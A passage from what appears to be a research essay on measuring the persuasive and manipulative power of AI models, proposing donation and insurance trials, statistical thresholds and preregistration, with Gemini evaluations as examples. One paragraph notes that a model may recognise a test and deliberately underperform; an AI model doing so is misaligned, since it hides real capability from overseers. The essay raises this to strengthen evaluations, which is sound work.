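The study estimates only one of these four numbers, the extra share who pay, using much smaller sums. To cause £1 billion of extra losses at the same rates, the criminals would have to message nearly 600 million people. A threshold in pence is therefore not enough by itself to show that a model could cause severe harm.

A threshold in pence is better suited to deciding when to test further. Google uses its alert thresholds this way. Gemini 3 Pro crossed the alert threshold for cyberattacks by solving 11 of 12 hard challenges. Google then tested it on 13 challenges that were more realistic. The model completed none of them, so Google concluded that it was below the critical level. A developer could likewise follow a worrying donation result with a test that uses larger sums or a less appealing recipient. A false alarm would then lead to another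 study instead of blocking a release.

Suppose the developer decides to investigate any model that raises over 5p more per person than its predecessor. The table shows four possible results, assuming a standard deviation of 40p.

| New model's lead (invented data) | People per group | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1p | 400 | −4.5p to 6.5p | Inconclusive |
| 1p | 2,800 | −1.1p to 3.1p | Below the threshold |
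| 4p | 2,800 | 1.9p to 6.1p | Inconclusive |
| 8p | 2,800 | 5.9p to 10.1p | Above the threshold |

Neither result in the first two rows is statistically significant, but only the second rules out a lead of more than 5p. If every non-significant result counted as reassuring, a developer could pass the test by recruiting fewer people. A better rule would be to pass the model only if the whole interval is below 5p, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. If the two models are equally persuasive, a study with about 1,000 people per group has an 80% chance of ruling out a lead of more than 5p.

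Google already applies a rule like this to its critical levels. If it can't rule out that a model has reached one, it adds safeguards as a precaution. But its finding that Gemini 3 Pro had "no significant uplift versus prior models" in manipulation is only weakly reassuring, because the study was too small to rule out a worrying increase.

Comparing each model only with its predecessor can miss a gradual increase in persuasiveness. If four releases in a row each raise 4p more than the last, none crosses the 5p threshold, but the fourth raises 16p more than the model the developer started with. The developer therefore also needs a limit on the total effect compared with a control group.

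Even a precise null result applies only to the task, participants and instructions in the study. It also assumes that the model performed as well as it could. A model that refuses to ask for money, or that recognises the test and deliberately underperforms, will look harmless. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and a persuasion trial needs to check for both. The developer should also choose the model's instructions by testing which ones raise the most money.

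### Small stakes and ethical limits

A test with a £1 bonus may overstate what a model could do when larger sums are at stake. It may also understate it, because the test allows only one short conversation, whereas a criminal could talk to a victim for weeks, pose as someone they trust and invent an emergency. Nobody knows how large either error is, so a developer can't correct for them by scaling the result up or down.

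Varying the stakes would help with the first error. A developer could offer some people £1, others a one-in-ten chance of £10 and others a one-in-a-hundred chance of £100, and ask all of them how much they would give away if they won. If the AI's effect fell from 20% of the money to 10% and then 5%, the developer would have a good reason not to extrapolate from the £1 result. But a small chance of winning £100 is still very different from a person's savings.

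The second error is harder to reduce, because ethics committees won't let researchers defraud people realistically. Money is also a poor measure of some harms in mental health, companionship and romance, which Akbulut and colleagues list among the areas that still need testing. For example, a lonely person might become dependent on a chatbot.

Researchers could test whether AI can influence more serious decisions, without putting anyone at risk, by having it promote something beneficial. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest studying vaccination and dieting, and an experiment could record whether participants get a vaccine that doctors already recommend for them. But people may be much easier to persuade to do something that is good for them, so a large effect on vaccination wouldn't show that the same model could talk them into a harmful treatment.

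### A trial that uses both kinds of measure

A developer could compare a new model with its predecessor in a study of 16,800 people, with half randomly assigned to a charity task and half to an insurance task. Within each task, 2,800 people would talk to the new model, 2,800 to its predecessor, and 2,800 would have a neutral chat that ends with the same request but includes no arguments for it.

In the charity task, the AI asks people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and the researchers send the donations to the charity.

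In the insurance task, participants start with a £1 bonus and a 10% chance of losing it. The AI tries to sell them insurance that replaces the pound if they lose it. The insurance costs 30p but pays out only 10p on average, so buyers lose an average of 20p. The researchers tell everyone the odds, warn them that the chatbot may argue against their interests, and then carry out the draw. Some cautious people will buy the insurance without being persuaded, and the neutral group shows how many. This task is closer to mis-selling than a donation task is, and buying poor insurance, unlike donating, doesn't make participants look generous.

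Participants answer the attitude questions after making their choice. In the petition experiments they answered first, and someone who had just given a petition a high rating might have signed it to be consistent. With the new order, people who have just given away 50p may justify it by rating the charity more highly. But the ratings can no longer influence the choice, which is harder to measure precisely. To make the attitude results more precise without revealing the purpose of the study, the researchers could ask for people's initial views a week earlier, in a survey that also covers other charities and products.

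At the end, participants say how likely they thought the payments were to be real. The researchers should compare the groups' answers but keep the doubters in the main analysis. If the new model makes more people suspicious than the neutral chat does, dropping them would make the groups no longer comparable.

A few months later, the researchers invite everyone back to answer the attitude questions and make the same choice with a new bonus. These results would usually arrive too late for the release decision, but the developer could use them to set the threshold for the next model.

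| Part of the design | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|
| Real payments | Participants give hypothetical answers, or learn to distrust later studies |
| Charity and insurance tasks | The result depends on one kind of action, or on people wanting to look generous |
| Attitude questions after the choice | The study misses people who changed their minds but kept their money, or the questions influence the choice |
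| Ratings that can't trigger a review | The developer mistakes a likeable model for a persuasive one |
| Neutral chat with the same request | The developer mistakes the effect of simply asking for the effect of the arguments |
| Predecessor tested at the same time | An unusually generous group of participants makes the new model look more persuasive than the old one |
| Question about whether the payments were real | Suspicion hides or distorts the effect |
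| Invitation to return months later | The developer mistakes a brief effect for a lasting one |
| Preregistration | The developer chooses the outcome or threshold after seeing the results |

Preregistration should also specify which model version's result will count. Otherwise, a developer that tests several versions during development, as Google did with Gemini 3 Pro, could choose the one with the most reassuring result.

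With 2,800 people per group, the trial could detect a difference of 3p in donations or about 4 percentage points in insurance sales. The main session would cost about £4 per participant. A five-minute survey beforehand would add £1 each, and the follow-up would add another £1 per person recruited if half of them came back. The total is about £100,000, excluding commission and staff time. Recruitment would take two to three weeks at the pace of the two petition experiments.

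A company that trains frontier models could afford that, though not for every update. If the developer only needed to detect differences of 5p in donations, it could recruit 1,000 people per group for about £36,000, but it might miss a difference of 6 percentage points in insurance sales. Academic groups with less money could drop the follow-up or one of the tasks, but they should keep the payments real.
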